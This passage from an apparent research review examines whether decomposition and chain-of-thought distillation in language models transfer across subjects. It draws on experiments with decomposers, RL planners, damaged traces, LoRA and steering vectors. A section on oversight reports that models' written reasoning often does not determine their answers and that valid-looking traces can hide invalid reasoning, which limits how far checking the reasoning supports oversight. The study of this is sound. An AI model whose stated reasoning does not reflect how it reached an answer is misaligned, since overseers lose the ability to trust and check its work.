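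Some of the harm may come from the answer format, though. The solvers learned to answer each sub-question before giving a final answer, and even the one trained on DROP scored only 20.34 there. Wu and colleagues found that these solvers sometimes gave the answer to a sub-question as the final answer. When they trained a solver on DROP to give only the final answer, it scored 72.55, far above GPT-3.5, and it did about as well without any sub-questions (72.29). So solving is not always harder to distil than splitting. On GSM8K, however, the same change cut the score from 51.55 to 6.44. They did not test these direct solvers on the other dataset, so it is unclear how much of the drop to 7.98 was a loss of ability.

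### What the training did to the student's own solving

Training Vicuna to split questions also made it worse at solving them. When the original Vicuna answered sub-questions written by the trained decomposer, it scored 28.35 on GSM8K and 26.63 on DROP. When the decomposer answered its own sub-questions, it scored 5.99 and 7.87. The decomposer may have learned to respond to every problem with a list of questions, and kept writing questions when it should have answered them, but the scores alone aren't enough to rule out a loss of arithmetic skill.

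Training on texts that combined splitting and solving did not help either. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on worked mathematics solutions, with and without a list of sub-questions. Its average over eight mathematics tests was 20.9 before training, 18.3 after training on solutions alone and 17.7 with the sub-questions added. A Llama model had the same average after training on either kind of text. The researchers suggest that splitting questions and solving them are dissimilar abilities.

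Other recent work shows that the damage is avoidable. *DCAS* (2026) describes a coding agent that was trained only on the planning turns of recorded sessions and improved even when it worked without a plan. The paper's explanation is that the agent had learned how to divide the work and when to stop exploring and act. In *Correct Is Not Enough*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a planner with RL, rewarding it when its reasoning helped a second, frozen model reach the right answer. The planner did not get worse at solving mathematics problems itself. However, it writes out its reasoning and not just a list of questions, so its training is much closer to ordinary problem solving.

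### When a way of splitting carries over

Two years before the Vicuna experiment, researchers at Google had reached a less hopeful view of transfer. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) did not train a model but used examples in the prompt to show it how to break a problem into easier ones. The model then solved the easier problems in order, with each answer added to the prompt for the next.

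Within a single task, least-to-most prompting worked well on problems longer than its examples. Magister's fine-tuned model had failed to join the last letters of a list of words as soon as the lists grew longer. On the same task, least-to-most prompting with examples of two and three words reached 74.0% on lists of twelve, compared with 31.8% for ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. On GSM8K, its advantage was only 1.5 points overall, but about six points on problems that need five or more steps.

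Zhou and colleagues write that decomposition prompts typically do not generalise well across domains. A prompt that shows how to split mathematics problems does not teach a model to split a commonsense question such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" They give no measurements for this, and a prompt may transfer less well than training does. Still, the example weakens the idea that splitting needs little knowledge. The useful sub-questions are when Aristotle lived and when the laptop was invented, but the question doesn't mention dates, so whoever splits it must already know that dates will settle it. In the Messi question, by contrast, the word "older" points to the ages, and in DROP and GSM8K the text usually supplies the facts. The swap between those two datasets was therefore a fairly easy test of transfer.

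Splitting can be hard within a domain too. Zhou and colleagues found that, when given handwritten splits, their model could solve nearly every GSM8K problem it had previously failed. They remark that splitting a mathematics problem into parts one can solve essentially solves it. If so, splitting mathematics problems is too hard for a small model to learn from a few thousand examples, and better splits could raise Vicuna's best score of 67.78 considerably.

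### A good split depends on the solver

Both groups assume that how good a split is depends only on the question. In *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example*, Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues (2026) argue that it also depends on which solver handles the parts. In their tasks, a system must find a program that turns example inputs into the matching outputs. One example turns the list [9, 1, 4, 0, 1] into [14, 4], which a program can do by subtracting 2 from every number, keeping the positive results and doubling them. The decomposer predicts the list after the first step, which should be [7, −1, 2, −2, −1], and the solver writes an operation that produces it.

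Suppose the decomposer predicts [7, 0, 2, 3, −1] instead. Three of the five numbers are right, so training by imitation penalises the prediction only lightly. But the input contains two 1s, and the prediction changes one to 0 and the other to −1. No single operation in the programming language can do that, so the solver cannot write a correct one.

The researchers compared two decomposers that worked with the same frozen solver. One learned only to imitate reference steps. The other also received a reward that rose with the solver's probability of writing the correct operation from the predicted step. The table gives averages over five training runs on Deepcoder, a set of list-processing tasks.

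| Measure | Imitation only | Imitation and reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted steps identical to the reference | 79.2% | 31.7% |
| Correct operations written from the predicted steps | 73.0% | 87.2% |
| Whole tasks solved | 66.5% | 73.6% |
| Whole tasks solved, programs longer than in training | 33.3% | 40.7% |

The rewarded decomposer agreed with the reference far less often but solved more tasks. The two methods tied at 94.1% on string-processing tasks where the order of the steps is fixed, so the advantage seems to come from choosing among possible splits. The advantage also carried over to 129 list tasks from another source, where decomposers trained on a related set of tasks solved 42.3% with the reward and 33.0% without it.

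The solver completed 94.7% of the Deepcoder tasks when it received the exact reference steps, so most of the imitator's losses must come from its own wrong predictions. Some of these were nearly correct, but the solver still could not use them. The main experiments also used very small models trained from scratch. A test with Llama-3.1-8B found a difference in the same direction, with 69 of 200 tasks solved against 61, but chance alone would produce a gap like that about one time in ten.

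Sub-questions in plain language seem less tied to a particular solver. GPT-3.5 had filtered the lists of sub-questions used to train Vicuna, but the trained decomposer also helped GPT-4. On a subset of GSM8K, GPT-4 scored 91.5 with the trained Vicuna's sub-questions and 88.5 with the untrained Vicuna's. Chen and colleagues had a similar result with RL. They rewarded a decomposer when a Qwen model solved the problem at least once using its sub-questions, then gave the sub-questions as hints to other models training on hard problems. Llama-3.2-3B averaged 15.2 on their mathematics tests after training with these hints and 14.0 after ordinary RL. Both results show transfer between models but not between domains, since all the problems were mathematical.

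### Planners trained by reinforcement learning

Wu and colleagues suggested using RL, with a signal from the solver, to improve their decomposer. Several groups have since done this for agents in which a planner sets sub-goals and other components carry them out. *In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that training only the planner with RL, inside the running system, worked far better than supervised fine-tuning on fixed examples. The Vicuna experiment used only supervised fine-tuning, so its small transfer may understate what a decomposer can learn.

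*Planner Matters!* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest test of whether such a planner transfers. The team used RL to train planners on 320 tasks from four websites, kept the model that clicks and types frozen, and then tested the planners on five categories of tasks from other collections. The right baseline is the same system before RL.

| Category of unfamiliar task | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before → after RL | Qwen3-VL-8B, before → after RL |
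| --- | --- | --- |
| Information | 15.4 → 21.8 | 21.8 → 26.9 |
| Service | 21.2 → 23.5 | 27.1 → 23.5 |
| Entertainment | 3.4 → 10.3 | 20.7 → 17.2 |
| Travel | 3.2 → 12.9 | 16.1 → 9.7 |
| Wikipedia | 41.0 → 44.0 | 54.0 → 51.0 |

Training improved the planner built on the older model in every category but made the one built on the newer model worse in four out of five. *Planner Matters!* still calls the generalisation robust, citing the newer model's lead over other methods on the Wikipedia tasks. However, the untrained version scored even higher on those tasks, so the lead comes from dividing the work among components. Some categories appear to contain only about 30 tasks, so single results mean little, but the results as a whole do not show reliable transfer even from one set of websites to another.

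### Sub-questions as an aid to oversight

Decomposition also matters to researchers who study how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, because someone who cannot judge a long argument may still be able to check its parts one at a time. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) describes this as reducing oversight of a difficult problem to supervising the solutions to its sub-problems and combining them. A well-known version is iterated amplification, which Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), it combines answers to easier sub-questions into a training signal for a hard one. If a decomposer transferred well, overseers could use it in fields where nobody has written example splits.

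Checking the parts is useful only if the model's answer depends on them. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested whether it does in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, using 1,200 multiple-choice questions and a chat model from Anthropic. They compared an ordinary chain of thought with two kinds of decomposition. In one, the model wrote and answered its sub-questions in a single text. In the other, called factored decomposition, it answered each sub-question in a fresh context, without seeing the original question.

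| Measure | Chain of thought | Sub-questions in one text | Sub-questions in separate contexts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after someone inserted a mistake into the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Points of accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

(In the second row, the "someone" was the same model, working from a separate prompt.) With an ordinary chain of thought, the model usually gave the same answer even when its reasoning contained a planted error, so a person checking the reasoning would often have checked steps that did not affect the answer. The answer depended much more on the written steps when the model used sub-questions. Sub-questions protected the model from a misleading hint only when it answered them in separate contexts that did not include the hint, and this lowered accuracy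 by about four points. Radhakrishnan and colleagues used only prompting and one model, and they left open whether training a model to decompose questions would remove the trade-off.

Newer work on oversight is cautious about decomposition. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) calls it a core strategy for overseeing capable systems but notes that such frameworks have had limited empirical validation. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that splitting a question helps only if people can judge each part more reliably than the whole. Whether they can do so in AI safety research is an open question. One part might be deciding how relevant an experiment is to whether a model is scheming, and experts may disagree about that as much as about the original question.

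Training a decomposer to help a solver can also make the overseer's job harder. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a class has 50 students, of whom 28 belong to a mathematics club, 21 to a science club and 6 to neither, and the task is to find how many belong to both. Their decomposer asked how to apply "principles of set theory", which may prompt a solver but has no definite answer for a person to check. When they dropped the format requirement and rewarded success on a single attempt, the decomposer stopped asking questions and wrote out the full solution, including the answer, 5. The overseer would then have to judge a complete solution again.

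## What the training changes: damaged demonstrations and measurements inside the model

Researchers can't tell from a higher score alone whether the student learned a new procedure or only a cue to use an ability it already had. They have tried to distinguish the two by training on deliberately damaged demonstrations and by measuring activity inside the model.

### Damaging long traces

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long mathematics traces written by QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model. All the traces ended in the right answer. The researchers then separately fine-tuned the original model on damaged versions of the data. The table gives average scores on four sets of competition problems (MATH500, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and OlympiadBench).

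| Training data | What the researchers did | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Tested the original model | 54.2 |
| Intact traces | Left the traces alone | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | Used as many traces that ended in a wrong answer | 63.1 |
| Keywords removed | Took out phrases such as "wait" and "let me think again" | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits randomised | Replaced them with random digits from 0 to 9 | 62.0 |
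| All digits randomised | Did the same to every digit | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | Put the steps of each trace in random order | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted | Kept only the tidy solution that follows the reasoning | 49.5 |
| Foreign steps inserted | Replaced every step with one from another problem's trace | 44.5 |

The paper gives 56.7 as the original model's average, but the four scores it lists average 54.2. A step is a stretch of reasoning between one change of direction and the next. Another language model marked the boundaries. When the researchers shuffled, deleted or replaced steps, they left the final worked solution intact.

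Training on wrong answers did little harm. The student trained on them scored 88.6 on MATH500, compared with 89.2 for the student trained on intact traces. Their averages differed by 3.2 points, and three AIME problems account for 2.5 of those points.

The drop from 62.0 to 2.7 when the last 30% of the digits became random probably happened because the right digit was no longer the most common one in each place. With 70% of digits randomised, the right digit still appears in a given place about 37% of the time (the 30% left alone plus a tenth of the rest) and each wrong digit 7% of the time, so a student that fits the data well gives the right digit the highest probability. With every digit randomised, all ten are equally likely, so the student learns to write random numbers. The student's tolerance of wrong digits therefore doesn't mean that the arithmetic in the traces is unimportant.

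The students trained on disordered steps learned to write disordered reasoning. After training on shuffled steps, over 92% of responses opened with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. After training on foreign steps, the student would write a "Case 2" without a "Case 1". Both students wrote long responses full of checking words, so length and vocabulary can't explain the 12-point gain from training on intact traces.

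The most harmful change Li and colleagues made was to content, so their results don't fully support their conclusion that the structure of a trace matters and the content of its steps does not. When they shuffled, deleted or replaced only a third of the steps, the average scores were 62.3, 62.3 and 63.7, about the same as with wrong answers. It seems that a student model can still learn from traces with moderate damage of either kind, as long as a correct pattern remains.

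All four tests are mathematical, so these results don't show how far the student's new skill carries beyond mathematics. The group's larger training sets combined 12,000 mathematics problems with 5,000 programming problems, so a higher score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, isn't transfer either. Results on tests of other abilities were mixed. Training on 17,000 of QwQ's traces raised the score on a broad knowledge test from 74.1 to 78.4 but lowered the score on school arithmetic in several languages from 42.3 to 33.0. Training on the same number of DeepSeek-R1 traces lowered the knowledge score to 73.0.

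### Scrambled explanations that still help

An earlier experiment seems to contradict the shuffling result. In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) trained three small student models on commonsense questions with short explanations from a larger model. They placed the explanation before or after the answer, and in some versions scrambled its words. The table gives accuracy for GPT-2, the oldest of the three.

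| Training text | CommonsenseQA | OpenbookQA | QuaRel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 63.1 | 60.2 | 59.1 |
| Explanation, then answer | 67.2 | 69.7 | 66.3 |
| Scrambled explanation, then answer | 34.6 | 41.6 | 32.9 |
| Answer, then explanation | 70.9 | 70.3 | 71.0 |
| Answer, then scrambled explanation | 69.6 | 70.2 | 70.6 |

A student model that answers before explaining can't use its explanation to find the answer. The explanation must have helped during training, probably by linking words in the question to the facts that determine the answer. For a question about two surfaces, the useful words might be "friction" and "rougher", in any order. Wadhwa and colleagues found that a few key words from each explanation worked as well as the whole text.

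When the explanation comes first, the student has to write the scrambled text and then base its answer on it. QuaRel questions have only two options, so a score of 32.9 is far below chance, probably because many responses contained no readable answer. In a related test, the researchers masked most of the words in the explanations. Students that had to write such an explanation first often produced mask symbols until they reached the length limit.

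In both papers, scrambling the traces does harm when they precede the answer, as they do in ordinary chain-of-thought fine-tuning, although one group moved whole steps and the other moved single words. But the improvement with answers first matters for interpreting other experiments, because it shows that training on explanations can raise a score without any step-by-step reasoning at test time. There is little reason to expect a gain from associations such as "rough" with "friction" to carry over to another subject.

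### What a wrong answer leaves intact

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, looked more closely at traces that end in a wrong answer. They trained small base models on solutions written by people, correct solutions from the larger Gemma-2-27B-IT, or wrong solutions from the same model. On GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B scored 29% after training on the human solutions, 38% with the correct model-written ones and 40% with the wrong ones. On the harder MATH500, the scores were 17%, 23% and 19%. (These are the best test scores at any point in training, which flatters every student.)

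The researchers offer two explanations, one of which is that a wrong answer often follows mostly sound reasoning. Of ten wrong-answer traces they read from the Gemma teacher, six had only minor problems, while four of ten correct-answer traces were fundamentally flawed. In one flawed trace, the model had to count the ways to choose four courses out of six, including English and at least one of two mathematics courses. It added three overlapping cases, 3 + 3 + 3, and got 9, which happens to be right.

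To test how much sound reasoning the student needs, the researchers had Gemma write solutions full of invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with correct solutions. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 23% with no flawed solutions to 18% when a quarter were flawed, 14% when half were and 8% when all were. The student scored 12% before fine-tuning, so training only on flawed solutions lowered its accuracy. On the number game Countdown, training on correct traces gave about twice the accuracy of training on wrong ones.

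The other explanation is that a student learns more easily from text close to what it would write itself. Paraphrasing the human solutions with Gemma raised the 2-billion-weight student's score from 17% to 20% and a 9-billion-weight student's from 30% to 37%. But the paraphrases were only slightly more predictable to the student, so they may have helped in some other way, such as by making steps more explicit. Familiar wording was clearly not enough by itself, because the wholly flawed solutions were about as predictable to the student as the correct ones.

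Other work suggests that even a trace unrelated to the problem can be useful. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam (2025) trained transformers from scratch on steps from a formal solver. Models trained on traces unrelated to their problems did about as well as models trained on correct traces, and better on unfamiliar kinds of problem. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) describes a similar experiment with pretrained Llama and Qwen models. The fine-tuning examples had correct answers, but models fine-tuned on wrong steps did better at question answering than models fine-tuned on correct steps.

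Correct final answers can't explain why these students did well, since the shuffled mathematics traces also ended in intact solutions. The kind of task is a more likely reason. Solving a competition problem usually requires results from earlier steps, while a model may be able to answer many simpler questions internally, whatever it writes first.

How often trace and answer agree also depends on how familiar the problem is. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) tested models on school mathematics problems whose steps a program could check. On problems as deep as those in training, correct answers and valid traces nearly always went together. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of correct answers came with an invalid trace. More than half of these traces passed every check of arithmetic and syntax, and failed only because they misstated which quantities depended on which others. A correct answer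 on an unfamiliar problem is therefore weak evidence that the written procedure carried over, though the invalid traces don't prove that the models solved the problems without reasoning.

### Teaching habits before reinforcement learning

If the useful part of a trace is a way of working, a model should be able to learn it without correct answers. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* with two base models of 3 billion weights each. After the same RL on Countdown, Qwen-2.5-3B solved about 60% of problems and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%. Even before this training, Qwen checked its results and dropped failing approaches more often than Llama did.

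The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on a small set of traces that showed checking, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. After this fine-tuning, RL brought Llama up to Qwen's level. Traces that showed the same habits but reached wrong solutions worked equally well. Empty traces and traces of placeholder tokens, matched in length to the real ones, left Llama at about 30–35%, so extra length did not explain the improvement.

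During RL, the model backtracked and checked its work more often, and used the other two habits less. RL can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes produces, which may be why the preparation mattered so much. The experiment doesn't show that fine-tuning on wrong solutions would have been enough without the RL stage, in which a checker rewarded correct answers.

Gandhi and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer to transfer. They selected mathematics web pages that contained these habits, had another model rewrite them as questions with worked thoughts and answers, and trained Llama on the result. After RL on Countdown, Llama again matched Qwen. A version trained on the same amount of mathematical text with few such habits improved much less. The habits had therefore carried over from general mathematical writing to Countdown, although that puzzle is still arithmetic.

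### How small a change is enough

Another approach is to limit how much the model can change. Li and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with LoRA's small corrections on the same 17,000 traces from QwQ. LoRA scored 86.6 on MATH500, against 87.8 for full fine-tuning, and 56.2 on LiveCodeBench, against 57.9. Both scored 33.3 on AIME. Earlier work had found LoRA much weaker than full fine-tuning at teaching a model new knowledge, so Li and colleagues suggest that long-chain training mainly teaches patterns of reasoning.

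In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1. They set the correction's inner width to 1, which makes it about as small as LoRA allows.

| Test | Before training | Smallest LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 50.0 | 60.0 |
| MATH500 | 83.4 | 91.0 | 92.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 49.0 | 58.1 | 59.1 |

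The small correction produced 73% to 90% of the gain from full training, and on GPQA-Diamond the two trained models' scores differed by only two questions. The science gain shows that one small change can improve results in more than one subject, but it isn't clear evidence of transfer from mathematics because the training problems were diverse.

We would expect a small change if the model mostly had the ability already. But although the LoRA used just under 0.03% as many weights as the 32-billion-weight model, that is still nearly ten million numbers, enough to store a good deal of new information. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) found that far smaller changes can work, but only for RL on large models. They worked less well with other training, which suggests that supervised fine-tuning needs larger changes.

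### Steering a model from inside

For each token, every layer of a transformer produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. A steering vector is a list of the same length that researchers add to the activations while the model is writing, to make some behaviour more likely. To find one for backtracking, they can average the activations shortly before the model changes its approach and subtract the average over the traces as a whole:

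$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{before backtracking}} - \bar{a}_{\text{overall}}$$

The vector $v$ is the difference between two averages of the model's activations. If there were only three activations and the averages were (2, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), $v$ would be (1, 0, −1). While the model generates text, the researchers replace its activations $a$ with $a + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If adding the vector makes the model backtrack more often, its direction plays some part in causing the behaviour.

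In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) computed such vectors for the base model Llama-3.1-8B and for a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on traces from R1. The researchers ran both models on the same traces and took activations from about 8 to 13 tokens before each change of approach. The two vectors were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

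Adding the base model's vector to the fine-tuned model made it write "wait" and "hmm" more often, about as effectively as adding the fine-tuned model's own vector. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. The base model therefore already represented something relevant to backtracking, and fine-tuning taught it to respond to that signal in a new way. This is somewhere between eliciting an ability and teaching one. It is also only part of the mechanism, because the vector's direction was often active when the model did not backtrack. Ward and colleagues examined only one fine-tuned model.

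Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested how much of a reasoning model's advantage its base model could gain through steering. They sorted the sentences in the reasoning model's traces into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal, and trained a vector to produce each kind in the base model. They then ran both models side by side and steered the base model only when the two disagreed on the next token. In those cases, they used the reasoning model's activations to identify the kind of step it was about to take and added the matching vector to the base model, which still wrote the token itself.

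The table gives MATH500 accuracy for three reasoning models built from Qwen2.5-32B.

| Reasoning model | Training | Base model | Base model with steering | Reasoning model's own score | Share of the gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | RL | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B | SFT | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | SFT, then RL | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14% |

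Across three mathematics tests, steering closed about 76% of the gap for four RL models of different sizes. The paper reports 11% for SFT models. That figure seems to include QwQ, because the four purely distilled models average 8.5%. Steering closed essentially none of the gap for the two smallest distilled models. Replacing the trained vectors with random ones made the base models worse, so an arbitrary disturbance does not explain the success with RL models.

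Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use procedures it already has, while distillation also teaches new ones. The paper's title fits RL better than chain-of-thought fine-tuning. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that better vectors might close more of the gap for distilled models, so the low figure doesn't prove the procedures were new. But it is the best evidence so far against the view that all chain-of-thought fine-tuning only elicits procedures the model already has.

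The amount of data may explain why this differs from the LoRA results. DeepSeek trained its distilled models on about 800,000 examples, compared with 1,000 to 17,000 in the LoRA experiments. A small dataset may mostly bring out what a strong model can already do, while a very large one could teach it something new.

### Do different subjects use the same parts of a model?

A procedure should carry over more easily between two subjects if both already depend on the same parts of the model. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, looked for such overlap in six instruction-tuned models with 24 to 123 billion weights. They used 46 short tasks in language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

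For each task, the researchers wrote pairs of nearly identical prompts with different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the difference in the model's answer and kept the top 0.1%. Tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. When the researchers interfered with one task's top neurons, accuracy fell by 25.9 points on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5 points on tasks in other domains.

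If fine-tuning on mathematics improves this shared machinery, programming and logic should benefit more than questions about people or physical objects. This prediction is tentative because Han and colleagues tested immediate answers, with no chain of thought, and did not fine-tune any models. A habit such as rechecking a doubtful step could depend on other neurons and still help in every subject.

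Evidence from steering points to more sharing across domains. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) fitted a steering vector only on mathematics while training four models with RL, then applied it to programming problems without further training. The share of LiveCodeBench problems that a model solved at least once in eight attempts rose by 1.5 to 3.0 points. The paper also reports a gain on logic questions. The improvements are small but all in the same direction.

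Wang and Lei (2026), in *Knowledge Vector of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that steering a model in different directions can produce similar gains. They computed separate vectors for deduction, induction (inferring a rule from cases) and abduction (inferring a likely explanation). The three were nearly perpendicular, but steering with each raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 76.3% to between 77.8% and 78.3%. These gains are only about 20 to 27 questions. They may not be specific to logic, because the comparison is with no steering rather than with a random vector.

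Much of what a model represents during a reasoning step also seems to be specific to the subject. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) used a small additional network, a sparse autoencoder, to separate the information in each step into individual features. The mix of features depended strongly on the domain. In programming, documentation and syntax made up over 45% of them. A student model trained on traces from one subject can therefore learn a lot that would not help it in another.

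### What elicitation predicts about transfer

If fine-tuning only brings out procedures the model learned in pretraining, a few examples should be enough, even if their answers are wrong. Training on mathematics traces should also improve performance in any subject where the base model already has the necessary procedures and knowledge, and the training subject would matter much less than the base model. If fine-tuning instead teaches a new procedure, the model might use it only on problems like those in the training data.

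The elicitation hypothesis also predicts that fine-tuning can't take a model beyond what its base model can do. Li and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with the same models before fine-tuning, giving the earlier versions many attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if any attempt was right. On OlympiadBench, a fine-tuned model solved about as many problems in one attempt as the earlier version did in 2 to 16. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B solved fewer than 10% of the problems in eight attempts, and fine-tuning hardly improved it.

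This fits elicitation well, though finding a solution on the first attempt may require something new, such as recognising a bad approach early. The results from damaged traces fit it less well. Shuffled traces contained all the words that might prompt a model to reason at length, and the student did write at length, but it improved little. A supporter of elicitation can reply that the student had the ability but learned to imitate the disorder instead. That is plausible, but it means the examples have to show how the steps connect, not just cue the model to reason.

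Elicitation doesn't guarantee broad transfer either. A student model may learn to use a procedure, such as checking its work, only when a question looks like mathematics, and so not use it on a medical question even though it could. In that case, a prompt or a steering vector should get the model to use the procedure without more training. If no such intervention worked, the model probably lacked the procedure.

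Two findings would count more directly against the hypothesis. One is that a fine-tuned student regularly solves problems its base model fails to solve in thousands of attempts, although the base model has learned all the necessary facts. The other is that a student learns, in one domain, a procedure that could not have been in the pretraining data and then uses it in another domain.

The steering method could also test transfer. Researchers could fine-tune a base model on mathematics traces alone, measure its gain in chemistry, and see how much of that gain they can reproduce with vectors from the base model. Venhoff and colleagues measured only mathematics, partly because their categories of reasoning step lean towards numerical work, so the test would first need categories that suit other subjects.

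## A thousand maths solutions, written short and written long

A direct way to test transfer is to train a model on maths solutions and then test it on other subjects. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this with short and long chains in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* Training on the short chains brought almost no benefit outside maths, while training on the long ones helped on most tests. The two experiments also differed in several other ways, so it is hard to tell whether length made the difference.

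### Short chains on a small model

The short chains came from MetaMath, a large set of step-by-step solutions based mainly on GSM8K and MATH problems. The researchers mixed them with an equal number of general conversations, because models that finished their training on maths alone could no longer follow other instructions. They fine-tuned the base model Mistral-7B on this mixture and, for comparison, on conversations alone.

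| Test | Content | Conversations only | Conversations and maths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic | 40.7 | 72.4 |
| MATH | Competition maths | 12.3 | 22.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Logic-grid puzzles | 4.8 | 6.3 |
| ProofWriter | Whether a set of rules implies a conclusion | 32.5 | 32.8 |
| LogiQA | Exam questions in logic | 37.0 | 34.9 |
| GPQA | Graduate science | 30.0 | 27.9 |
| MMLU-STEM | Science and engineering exams | 54.0 | 52.6 |
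| WinoGrande | Commonsense gap-filling | 75.8 | 72.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 54.1 | 52.7 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Mixed difficult tasks | 55.3 | 53.8 |

The model improved greatly at maths but got worse on six of the eight general tests. The paper's text gives the number as seven, but its table shows small gains on both ZebraLogic and ProofWriter. The average over the eight fell by only 1.2 points, so this looks more like a lack of transfer than serious damage. Training on maths solutions written as code gave a similar pattern.

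The limited transfer may not be specific to maths. Zhou and colleagues tried three other training sets, covering programming, mixed reasoning and general instructions, and each helped on only a few tests. Of the models given continued pretraining on mathematical text, DeepSeekMath did better, beating its base model on six of the eight tests, but Rho-Math improved on only four.

### Long chains on a larger model

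For long chains, Zhou and colleagues tested two models that other groups had released. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) started from tens of millions of maths problems, discarded those that strong models solved easily, and kept 817. They chose solutions with a clear structure and frequent checks. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) selected 1,000 questions, mostly in maths, and trained s1.1 on DeepSeek-R1's traces for those questions. Both groups fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had already undergone extensive instruction training.

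The table gives percentage accuracy, with the average number of tokens per response in brackets. In CRUX, the model has to give the input or output of short Python functions, and in HumanEval it has to write such functions. The last column is from an experiment described below.

| Test | Starting model | LIMO | s1.1 | s1.1 with short solutions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 95.9 (252) | 94.5 (1,165) | 94.9 (1,677) | 93.4 (290) |
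| MATH | 82.7 (496) | 89.3 (2,012) | 90.2 (2,942) | 81.3 (392) |
| LogiQA | 65.4 (414) | 73.1 (2,303) | 73.9 (3,854) | 59.6 (208) |
| GPQA-Diamond | 50.0 (443) | 55.1 (3,990) | 60.6 (4,318) | 53.5 (312) |
| ARC-Challenge | 93.3 (254) | 95.9 (892) | 95.4 (1,856) | 80.6 (172) |
| ZebraLogic | 26.4 (683) | 44.5 (2,710) | 37.0 (2,971) | 21.1 (529) |
| CRUX | 69.3 (167) | 77.5 (2,390) | 65.9 (2,359) | 52.1 (307) |
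| HumanEval | 87.2 (173) | 88.4 (228) | 87.8 (295) | 85.4 (226) |

LIMO improved on all six tests outside maths, most on ZebraLogic, where its responses were also four times as long. The only drop among the long-chain results was for s1.1 on CRUX, where it scored 3.4 points lower than the starting model while using 14 times as many tokens.

LIMO is better evidence of transfer from maths than s1.1, because it was trained only on maths. Zhou and colleagues describe the non-maths part of s1.1's data as a small fraction of standardised test questions, but the dataset's breakdown lists at least 168 questions on biology, physics, astronomy and computer science. The selection procedure also added GPQA questions from outside the Diamond test set whenever Gemini, the original teacher, answered them correctly. s1.1's gain on GPQA-Diamond therefore comes partly from practice on the same kind of question.

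Three groups found that LIMO improved in science, but the size of the gain is uncertain. Zhou and colleagues measured an increase of 5.1 points on GPQA-Diamond, or ten questions, while Ye and colleagues reported an increase from 48.0 to 66.7. Zhou's group stopped each response at 8,192 tokens and Ye's at 32,768, so some of LIMO's responses may have been cut off in Zhou's test. However, s1.1 scored 60.6 both in Zhou's test and in its developers' own, so the limit may not explain the whole difference. A third group, discussed below, measured an increase from 47.5 to 59.6.

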